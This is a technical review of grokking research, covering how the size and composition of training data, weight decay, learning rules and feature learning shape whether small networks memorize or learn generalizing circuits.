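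The transition was also smoother than in addition. Below the threshold, networks trained on film reviews reached about 67% test accuracy, and this rose gradually to about 80% with more data. On Yelp, cutting the training set from 352,000 reviews to a tenth of that lowered performance by only about 5%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that language needs messier representations than arithmetic. A simpler reason may be that single words such as "terrible" reveal much about a review, whereas modular addition has no comparable clues. When accuracy rises this gradually, the threshold depends largely on what accuracy counts as success.

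The instruction dataset also showed a threshold, though accuracy fluctuated more. Only the film reviews support the claim that larger models need more data, and even there, the highest accuracies came from wide networks trained on most of the reviews.

None of these experiments identified a circuit. Zhu and colleagues found that the parameter norm fell before test accuracy rose, but weight decay would shrink such large starting weights whether or not a new mechanism was forming.

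### The ratio of derived to basic facts

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies a task where the network has to combine two facts. For example, from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it must work out when Barack's wife was born without first writing down Michelle's name.

The experiment used synthetic facts. Each of 2,000 entities had 20 relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 basic facts. Chaining two of them gives a derived fact. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the basic facts as isolated facts, which the network was trained on individually but never as part of a derived fact. The training set contained all the basic facts and a random sample of the facts derived from the other 38,000. They varied the ratio of these derived facts to the 38,000 basic facts.

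With a ratio of 7.2, an eight-layer transformer fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps, when its accuracy on new derived facts was at most 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Higher ratios shortened the delay. With a ratio of 18, accuracy on new derived facts reached 96.7% before the network finished fitting its training set.

Wang and colleagues then fixed the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, so that basic and derived facts grew together. The gap between fitting the training set and generalizing stayed about the same, measured in epochs. They conclude that what matters is a critical data distribution and not a critical data size. (An epoch over twice as many facts contains twice as many updates, so the larger sets did take more updates.)

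This conflicts less with the results on modular addition than it seems to. Each of the 38,000 basic facts leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts of its own, so there are about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 possible derived facts. The ratio of derived to basic facts therefore cannot exceed about 19. Setting this ratio also sets the share of possible derived facts used for training, so in that sense it is equivalent to the training fraction in modular addition.

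Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by circuit efficiency, roughly measured by how many facts each circuit stores. A memorizing circuit stores every basic and derived fact in the training set. The generalizing circuit stores each basic fact once for the first step, and stores a second copy of those it uses in the second step. For 2,000 entities, the counts are as follows.

| Ratio | Share of possible derived facts in training | Facts stored by memorizing | Facts stored by the general circuit |
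|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 19% | 177,000 | 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 38% | 314,000 | 78,000 |
| 9 | 47% | 382,000 | 78,000 |
| 18 | 95% | 724,000 | 78,000 |

Doubling the number of entities doubles both counts, so neither circuit gains an advantage. If the number of entities is fixed, each added derived fact gives only the memorizing circuit more to store. The efficiency account therefore predicts both results, with a critical dataset size that grows with the number of facts the rule needs. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay, as the account predicts. But Wang and colleagues counted facts and did not measure the parameter norm each circuit needed.

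A higher ratio of derived to basic facts is not always better when the total amount of training is limited, because derived facts then take the place of basic ones. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) finds that a mixture of basic facts and reasoning examples can work better than either alone, and that the best mixture depends on the length of the reasoning chains. Longer chains also need far more data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) finds that the training data small language models need to combine two, three or four facts grows exponentially with the number of facts. Starting with easier examples reduced the requirement but did not remove it.

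### The circuit before and after grokking

Wang and colleagues used two methods to examine their network's intermediate states. With the logit lens, they applied the network's output layer to an intermediate state to see which entity or relation it most resembled. With causal tracing, they replaced one intermediate state with the corresponding state from a slightly different question and checked whether the answer changed.

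After grokking, the network answered in two steps. The lower layers looked up the first fact, so by layer 5 the logit lens showed the linking entity (Michelle, in the example). The upper layers then used this entity and the second relation to look up the answer.

Before grokking, the linking entity could already be read from the state at layer 5, but replacing that state had little effect on the answer. This effect grew considerably during grokking. The network therefore computed the first half of the solution early but learned to use it only later. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network most likely began by storing a separate answer for each complete question.

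This is much stronger evidence of a change in mechanism than an accuracy curve. But as in modular addition, there is better evidence for the general circuit than for the memorizing one, which Wang and colleagues infer mainly from the weak influence of the linking entity.

### Where generalization failed

Even after two million training steps, the network could answer questions about each isolated fact but got none of their combinations right. The circuit's structure may explain this failure. A fact needed in the second step of reasoning must be stored in the upper layers, and nothing in training leads the network to store it there if the fact never appears in that role.

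The network did not have this problem when it compared two entities, for example by age. It could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper ones, so a single copy of each fact was enough. After grokking, it also compared entities correctly using isolated facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the fact-combining experiment at a ratio of 7.2 and tested the two positions separately. They also tried a network that passes its input through the same four layers twice, so that both steps can use the same stored facts. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing layers this way helps. The last column shows the result for ordinary-language questions drawn from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts.

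| First fact | Second fact | Standard network, synthetic facts | Shared layers, synthetic facts | Shared layers, natural language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ordinary | perfect | 100% | 100% |
| isolated | ordinary | improves late | 97% | 98% |
| ordinary | isolated | near chance | 97% | 79% |
| isolated | isolated | near chance | 84% | 66% |

The second position is the obstacle. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) likewise finds that generalization in the second step depends on whether the relevant combinations appear in training.

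Zhang and colleagues also tested the mechanism by replacing the state that represents a linking entity with the state for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the network still answered correctly, and the success rate of these replacements rose along with test accuracy. States from isolated facts became interchangeable later than those from ordinary facts, which fits the late improvement in the second row of the table. The network had evidently learned one representation of each entity that it used across questions.

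### Changing the data to repair the failure

Adding more examples of the same kind does not seem to help models combine isolated facts. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), increasing the number of two-step training sentences from 10,000 to 20,000 improved accuracy on new combinations of ordinary facts but not on combinations of isolated ones.

Presenting the same facts in a second format can help a model generalize. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used a smaller version of Wang and colleagues' task, with 200 entities and a ratio of 12.6. They added a second copy of every basic fact but no new derived facts. A placeholder in each copy moved the fact to the position where the second step of a two-step question takes place. With the original data, accuracy on combinations of isolated facts stayed near zero, but with the extra copies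 it rose late in training to about 100%.

Three further versions show what this depended on:

- When only the isolated facts had extra copies, the network did not learn to combine them.
- When all the ordinary facts but only some of the isolated ones had extra copies, it learned to combine isolated facts only in part.
- When the researchers removed the two-step examples, the network could not combine ordinary facts either.

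Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the isolated facts to a circuit the network learned from ordinary facts. This is plausible, but they measured only accuracy and did not look for the circuit in the repaired network.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* why this check matters. They used networks with shared layers, which learn to combine isolated facts after about a million steps without any added derived facts. When the researchers added derived facts that used each isolated fact in both positions, the network learned within 300,000 steps. Whenever it answered correctly, they could use the logit lens to find the right linking entity in its middle layers, as in the network that had learned slowly.

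He and colleagues then added derived facts that used the isolated facts only in the second position. Accuracy again rose late, as it does in grokking, but the network reached its answers without a recognizable linking entity. They call this fake grokking.

The logit lens could have missed an entity stored in an unfamiliar form, but a second test also points to a different mechanism. The researchers taught the networks 2,000 new facts. Networks with the two-step circuit could quickly use a new fact in the first position but not in the second. The "fake grokked" networks memorized the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones. So the choice of derived facts can affect the mechanism as well as the speed of learning, at least in networks with shared layers.

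### Adding facts to real questions

Real question sets contain far fewer derived facts than these synthetic ones. 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, has only about one derived fact for every two basic facts. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) used a language model to add more of both kinds to it, then trained a small transformer from scratch.

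| Type of question | Basic facts | Derived facts | Ratio | Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two places | 120 → 1,000 | 60 → 8,000 | 0.5 → 8 | 59% → 96% |
| Chaining facts | 200 → 800 | 100 → 5,000 | 0.5 → 6.25 | 3% → 7% |

The network learned comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, almost perfectly when the facts were short statements, but improved much less when the facts were embedded in full paragraphs. It reached 93% accuracy on chained questions about ordinary facts but still failed on isolated facts. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with synthetic facts, so the cause may also be the same. However, Abramov and colleagues leave the analysis of the circuits to future work, so their only evidence is accuracy.

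The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the ratio from that of the amount of data. For the comparison questions, the number of facts grew from 180 to 9,000 while the ratio rose sixteenfold. A fairer test would add the same number of facts at several ratios. Abramov and colleagues report the best of three runs, although they say the runs differed by only 1–2%.

They report that even factually wrong synthetic data can help. Such data differ from the wrong labels in modular addition because they can still support the rule. If the generated facts put a city in the wrong country, the answer to a question about that city can still follow from those facts.

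It is unclear how much of this applies to training large language models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The models had to say when one of these others was born. The best models were right only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years. Unlike in the other experiments, the models could read the facts in the prompt and did not have to recall them. Still, the result suggests that ordinary text provides little training in this kind of two-step reasoning.

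### When a language model's memory is full

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) links generalization to another limit, the amount of information a network can store. The researchers first trained transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the number of strings grew, the amount a network stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with a million parameters could therefore store about 5,100 strings.

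Song and Ye, who used a similar method, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in their small arithmetic networks, so capacity per parameter varies between set-ups. When Morris and colleagues doubled the number of bits used to represent each parameter, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

A network can predict a passage of real text well because it has stored that passage or because it has learned how language works. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compared each network with a reference network trained on much more text. They measured memorization as the extra bits the network saved, compared with the reference, when predicting its own training passages.

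The networks mostly memorized small datasets. As the dataset size approached a network's capacity, the loss on unseen text rose. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the loss fell quickly. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network that cannot store every passage separately has to use what the passages have in common.

They call this grokking, but the change appeared across networks trained on datasets of different sizes, not late in the training of a single network. These results are closer to the progression that Huang and colleagues found in networks too small to memorize all their examples.

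The evidence here consists of losses and estimates of stored information, and no circuit has been identified. Morris and colleagues also show that reproducing a training passage is weak evidence of memorization. When given the first half of a passage, networks trained on their largest datasets completed unseen passages correctly almost exactly as often as training passages.

### Which examples speed up an attention head

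*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) measures how particular training examples affect a known mechanism in language models. It mainly studies induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated sequences. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

To estimate how much each training example would strengthen such a head, the researchers compared the weight changes the example produces in the head with the changes that would improve the head's performance. They then retrained four models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period when the heads normally form. In some runs they removed the most influential examples, up to 10% of the total, and in others they duplicated them.

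Removing these examples delayed or weakened the heads during that period, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random examples had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as computer code, tables of data and meaningless strings of repeated letters. They also affected other induction heads in the same model, but had far less effect on heads with different functions. Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe the patterns in these examples and write programs to generate more. After training with this synthetic data, induction heads were 10–16% stronger than in ordinary models at the same point in training.

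However, the examples affected when the heads formed much more than whether they formed. Heads in the altered runs eventually became about as strong as those in ordinary runs. Even when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of the examples during the period, the heads still grew noticeably stronger. The influential examples were spread evenly through training rather than concentrated just before the heads appeared.

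The score in these experiments directly measures how well a head finds the earlier occurrence of a repeated token, which test accuracy does not. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text also rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. This does not prove the heads caused the change, because repetitive examples could also have affected other parts of the model.

The experiments do not test a choice between memorizing and generalizing circuits. Chen and colleagues did not identify a lookup table that induction heads replace, and they did not vary the efficiency of the two mechanisms. Their results are closer to the effect of adding data above the threshold in modular addition, where a network reaches the same circuit sooner, than to ungrokking.

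## Is the training set the cause of the circuit that forms?

In modular addition, the training set is at least part of the cause. Removing enough examples makes a network that has learned the Fourier algorithm return to memorizing. But the examples are not the only cause, because networks with the same examples and starting weights can memorize or generalize depending on the procedure that updates their weights. Researchers also disagree about how the amount of data affects the outcome.

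### What a causal claim needs

To test whether the training set causes a circuit to form, an experiment has to change the training set, keep everything else the same, and examine the circuit as well as the accuracy. Accuracy alone is not enough because different mechanisms can produce similar learning curves. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) finds this in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, where the starting weights, weight decay and the number of examples can each produce such curves through a different mechanism.

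Most of the experiments in the earlier sections meet only part of this standard.

| Change to the training set | Evidence about the circuit | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random fractions of the addition table (Nanda and colleagues) | the Fourier algorithm in every network that generalized | the test set |
| Examples removed after generalization, or ungrokking (Varma and colleagues) | how much each circuit adds to the right logit | the test set, slightly |
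| More examples for single-circuit networks, to measure efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | the norm each circuit needs | the labels, which were random for memorizing networks |
| Symmetric instead of random split (Tian and colleagues) | frequencies in the output weights | how easy the test pairs are |
| Some labels made wrong (Doshi and colleagues) | effects of removing neurons | the number of correct examples |
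| Extra copies of basic facts (Venuto and Venuto) | none, only accuracy | the number of training sentences |
| Derived facts that use isolated facts only in the second position (He, Zhang and colleagues) | the linking entity, and how the network learns new facts | probably the number of derived facts |
| Influential examples removed from text (Chen and colleagues) | strength of induction heads | little, since removing random examples served as a control |

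Ungrokking is the best evidence that the number of examples matters. The researchers started with networks that already had the general circuit and only removed training examples, and the balance between the circuits shifted steadily with the number that remained. The change in the test set hardly matters, because it contained 12,379 pairs for the smallest training subset and 11,275 for the largest, so nearly all the test questions were the same.

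The best evidence on composition comes from the networks that combined facts. Some derived facts led to the two-step circuit, and others led to late generalization without it. Wrong labels also have a clear effect, but the memorization they produce is less surprising because fitting a wrong label requires it by definition.

Distillation is harder to classify, because the pairs stay the same while the teacher's outputs add information to each one.

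### Updates, time limits and test sets

When a network trains in batches of a fixed size, changing the number of examples also changes either how many times it uses each example or how many updates it makes. Suppose a network trains for 16,000 updates in batches of 500. It uses each example 4,000 times if there are 2,000 examples, but only 1,000 times if there are 8,000. Keeping the number of uses the same would require four times as many updates. Using the whole training set for every update, as many grokking experiments do, avoids this problem.

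The problem is serious in Tian and colleagues' experiment on x^y modulo 1997. As they enlarged the dataset, they reduced training from 150,000 epochs for the smallest dataset to 2,000 for the largest, so each example was used 1/75 as many times. According to their settings, the number of updates also fell, from 150,000 to about 62,000. Memorization disappeared as the dataset grew, but the networks trained on more data also had far fewer chances to memorize each example.

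A fixed limit on training time can make additional data look harmful. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) gave small transformers 50,000 updates to learn a method for comparing two five-letter strings of DNA, which required producing a table of 36 scores for each pair. The transformers generalized fastest with an intermediate number of examples and needed more updates with larger training sets. With a shorter limit, some of the larger sets could have appeared to prevent generalization. This slowdown did not occur with three-digit multiplication.

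The same study also measured memorization separately by attaching four random bits to each answer, which a network could get right only by memorizing them. With few examples, the networks learned the score tables and the random bits at a similar pace, and accuracy on new strings stayed low. With more examples, they learned the tables long before the bits. So with more data, the networks fitted more of the training set by using what the examples had in common. This evidence is useful because it compares the two kinds of learning within each network and does not define memorization as whatever generalization fails to explain. It does not identify the circuit, though, and a network may learn random bits differently from how it would memorize a score table.

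So and colleagues also changed the composition of a training set while keeping the test distribution the same. In one task, a cell's next state is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. In a large random sample, neither neighbour predicts the next state by itself, but in a small one, chance produces weak correlations. When the researchers deliberately added such correlations, the network generalized sooner. The particular examples in a small sample can therefore affect how quickly a network learns a rule, even if the correlations are not part of the rule.

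### Four routes from data to circuit

If the training set is a cause, it could act in several ways. In the efficiency account, memorizing more examples requires larger weights, so weight decay favours the rule as the training set grows. Weight decay has a different role in three other explanations.

**The size of the weights.** Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trained networks while holding the parameter norm at a chosen value, and then compared the losses at different norms. Training loss is high if the norm is too small and close to zero above a certain norm, so its curve looks like an L. Test loss is lowest around one norm and rises on both sides, like a U. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training set at a norm where it generalizes badly. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network reaches a norm at which it generalizes. If the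 starting norm is w₀, the norm that generalizes is w_c, and the weights shrink by a fraction γ per step, this takes about

ln(w₀/w_c)/γ steps.

Lyu and colleagues derived a delay of the same form. More data widen the range of norms at which a network generalizes, which shortens or removes the delay. With too few examples, no norm gives a low test error. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. For addition modulo 113, they observed a threshold at about 25% of the table.

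**Fixed and learned features.** Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a network first fits its examples in the kernel regime that Mohamadi and colleagues studied, with nearly fixed features, and learns better ones later. In this early, "lazy" stage, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output is approximately

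f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Here x is the input, and the gradient ∇f(w₀, x) shows how a small change in each weight affects the output. In the later, "rich" stage, the gradient changes along with the features. On this view, the memorizing circuit is whatever fit the network can make with features poorly suited to the task.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the input is a list of D numbers and the answer is half the square of one weighted sum of them. A network with fixed features needs about D²/(2ε) examples, where ε measures how well its starting features suit the task. A network that learns the relevant weighted sum needs a number of examples roughly proportional to D. If D is 100 and ε is 0.25, the two networks need about 20,000 and 100 examples, ignoring constFactors. With 1,000 examples, the network can generalize, but only after its features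 have changed. Grokking therefore needs an intermediate amount of data, because with too little the network fails even with learned features, and with enough for fixed features to work it generalizes from the start.

Tian and colleagues compare the set of weight settings that give a low loss on the training examples with the set that give a low loss on the test examples. A memorizing network is in the first set but not the second, and in grokking it later moves to where they overlap. Adding training examples brings the two sets closer together. Once they nearly coincide, no choice of learning rate or weight decay can produce grokking, and the network either learns the rule directly or fails to learn at all.

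Under all four accounts, more data should help a network generalize, so evidence that it does cannot distinguish between them. The accounts differ more on what should happen when examples are removed.

| Account | Effect of adding examples | Effect of removing most examples after generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | memorizing needs more norm, the rule does not | a return to memorization below a critical size that does not depend on the strength of weight decay |
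| Size of the weights | networks generalize at a wider range of norms | a return is possible if no norm generalizes with so few examples |
| Fixed and learned features | learned features become sufficient, and eventually the starting features do too | no reason to return, since the features are already learned |
| Low-loss regions | fewer weight settings fit only the training set | a return is possible, but nothing in the account drives it |

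### Which results tell the accounts apart

Ungrokking, in which a network that has generalized returns to memorizing after further training on a smaller dataset, supports the explanation based on circuit efficiency. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, and also correctly predicted that the strength of weight decay would not change the final accuracy. The explanation based on low-loss regions describes which weights fit the data, but not which of those weights training will reach. A network that has generalized still fits all the remaining examples after the others are removed, so something besides the need to fit the data must change its weights.

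The *Omnigrok* explanation is closer to the efficiency explanation than it looks. Liu and colleagues look for the weights with the lowest training loss at a given norm. If those weights memorize a small training set but generalize from a large one, then memorizing is more efficient for the small set and learning the rule is more efficient for the large set.

Results on the delay before generalization favour the account of fixed and learned features. Kumar and colleagues multiplied a network's output by a constant, which leaves its starting weights unchanged. With a larger constant, the network can fit its training examples with only slight changes to the weights, so its features change less. Adjusting this constant alone made grokking gradually disappear in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large starting weights also make features change less during training, which could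 explain why they delay generalization in *Omnigrok*.

Kumar and colleagues also observed grokking on modular arithmetic with no weight decay and a rising parameter norm, which they present as a counterexample to explanations based on weight decay and falling norms. This is a strong objection to the idea that a network must shrink its weights to generalize. But as with Singh and colleagues' networks, a rising norm does not rule out efficiency. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

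Holding the weight norm fixed does not show which explanation is right. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, Liu and colleagues almost eliminated the delay before generalization by starting with smaller weights and holding the norm at 80% of its usual starting value. This fits their own account, but smaller starting weights also make training less lazy, and a network with a fixed norm can lower its loss only by using that norm more efficiently.

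Tian and colleagues used the account based on low-loss regions to predict that the symmetric split would prevent grokking, and this prediction is the account's main success. The other accounts can also explain the result, because a symmetric half contains fewer distinct problems.

Tian and colleagues' direct test of alignment is less convincing. They divided the data in half and searched for weights that fitted one half and failed on the other, by combining updates that lowered the loss on the first half with updates that raised it on the second. With the smallest dataset, they found such weights easily. With the largest, accuracy was close to zero on both halves, and they acknowledge that the network may simply have become hard to train.

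A second test, with a different modulus, has a similar weakness. Grokking had never appeared on x^y modulo 1997, but when they changed the modulus to 997, it appeared at three intermediate dataset sizes. They explain that the training set for the harder task ruled out memorization before it contained enough information to learn the rule. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much information either task needs, so the explanation could fit many results.

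The accounts based on efficiency and on learned features may both be right, because they explain different things. Varma and colleagues explain which circuit eventually dominates but not why the general one develops slowly, which slow feature learning could explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two ideas by describing a network that moves quickly to a solution with its starting features and then slowly to one with learned features. Weight decay can start or speed up the second move. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) adds that features change slowly throughout training, rather than staying fixed and then suddenly starting to change.

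### Different outcomes from the same data

The training set does not determine the circuit on its own. *Grokking Can Be Steered* varies only the learning rule between networks trained on addition modulo 31, keeping the starting weights and the split into training and test pairs the same. Every network fitted its training pairs, which made up 60% of all pairs, but under some learning rules the networks never generalized. Whether 60% was enough for the Fourier algorithm to form therefore depended on the learning rule.

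Among the rules that led to grokking, the number of neurons that carried out the algorithm varied. The researchers estimated this number from a, the size of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective number of neurons = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²).

The number of neurons a network effectively uses can be estimated from their outgoing weights. Four neurons with equal outgoing weights count as 4, but if two of them have weights of zero, the count is 2. With standard training, the network used about 154 of the 256 neurons in its first hidden layer. When the researchers rescaled the updates so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the number rose to 254, and test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

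The network with the concentrated circuit adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, while the one with the distributed circuit better tolerated the loss of random neurons. On this task, then, the data and the learning rule together determine whether the network finds the general algorithm, and the learning rule strongly affects how the network implements it.

### Starting with part of the circuit

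Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, gave a new network part of a finished circuit. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 113. It fitted its training pairs by about step 800 and reached perfect test accuracy at step 1,939. They then copied its attention layer and the first of the two layers after it into a network whose other weights were random. The new network generalized within 200 steps without memorizing first. Copying only the attention layer had the same effect, and layers copied from earlier in training also worked, though final accuracy was slightly lower.

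This experiment intervenes on the circuit itself and shows that some networks can learn the task without memorizing first. The delay comes largely from having to build the middle layers. That fits the learned-features account, as well as the efficiency account's requirement that the general circuit be slower to learn. The experiment does not show which circuit a small training set would favour in the long run, because the researchers did not vary the amount of data.

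### Tracing answers to single examples

Eichin and colleagues also calculated how much each training example contributed to the network's answers. A trained network's output equals its output before training plus all the changes made during training. They split each change into one part for each training example and one for weight decay. When they calculated these parts finely enough, the sum reproduced every answer the transformer gave.

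At every stage, each example influenced answers throughout the table. After memorization, this influence became cyclic. An example strongly influenced pairs whose answers differed from its own by a multiple of about two, and the cycles became longer as training continued, as expected if the examples were jointly building the waves used in the Fourier algorithm. In the final stage, weight decay had more influence than the examples, mainly on the first and last layers, which is consistent with it removing what remains of the memorized answers.

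However, Eichin and colleagues state that their method is "not designed to provide causal explanations". The scores describe what each example contributed during one run, not what would have happened without it. If hundreds of examples push the network towards the same wave, each gets some of the credit, but the network might still have learned the wave if any one of them had been removed. In tests on images, the scores were poor predictors of how a network would behave after training on only part of the data, and so were two established methods.

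The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' finding that correctly labelled pairs were responsible for nearly all the growth of clean waves. The finding is good evidence of how those waves grew in that run, but only retraining without some of the pairs could show which pairs the network needed.

### When to measure the circuit

Comparisons between circuits also depend on when researchers measure them. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracks the effective rank of a network's embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions they use. In simple networks trained on arithmetic modulo 59, the rank at grokking was three to five times its final value. In transformers trained to convergence, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value.

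Early measurements can miss large differences that develop later. Truong trained networks at several fixed parameter norms. At the two lowest norms, the ranks were 46 and 48 when test accuracy first reached 90%, but 42 and 12 after 200,000 steps.

Truong's finding is relevant to comparisons between training sets, although Truong did not vary the amount of data and does not dispute any particular study's conclusion. Networks with more data grok sooner, so measuring each network when it groks means measuring them after different amounts of training. A difference in rank could then reflect timing instead of a lasting difference between circuits.

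The main comparisons here avoid this problem. Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies in finished networks, and Varma and colleagues measured efficiency at the end of training. Some measures also don't lag behind test accuracy. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the effective number of neurons changed little after test accuracy reached 95%. But waiting until the end is not always enough, because in some of Truong's networks the rank settled at about 22 after grokking and much later fell again, to about 4.

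### What the experiments leave open

None of these experiments fully meets the causal standard for networks trained from scratch. Meeting it would require a range of training set sizes, one fixed set of test pairs that excludes mirror images of training pairs, the same number of full-dataset updates for every network, and a check of the circuit, such as deleting its key frequencies. Ungrokking comes closest, but it starts from a network that has already generalized.

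It is also uncertain how separate the two mechanisms are. Varma and colleagues explain the sharp change in test accuracy by assuming that no circuits fall between the efficient, general ones and the inefficient, memorizing ones. But He, Wang and colleagues found noisy versions of the Fourier waves already present in a network that had only memorized. If that is common, adding data may gradually clean up one mechanism rather than replace it with another.

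No one has directly tested whether efficiency links the data to the circuit that forms. Such a test would keep the examples the same and make one circuit need more norm, for example by applying stronger weight decay to the parts of the network that the Fourier algorithm relies on. If efficiency is the link, the number of examples below which a network loses the rule should rise.

Two simpler experiments could also help. One would repeat ungrokking with the output multiplied by different constants. If that changed how long the networks took to lose the rule but not the number of examples at which they lost it, feature learning would control the timing and efficiency would control the outcome. The other would copy the middle layers of a grokked network into a new one, as Eichin and colleagues did, but train it on only about 400 pairs. If the efficiency account is right, the new network would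 generalize at first and then slowly return to memorizing.
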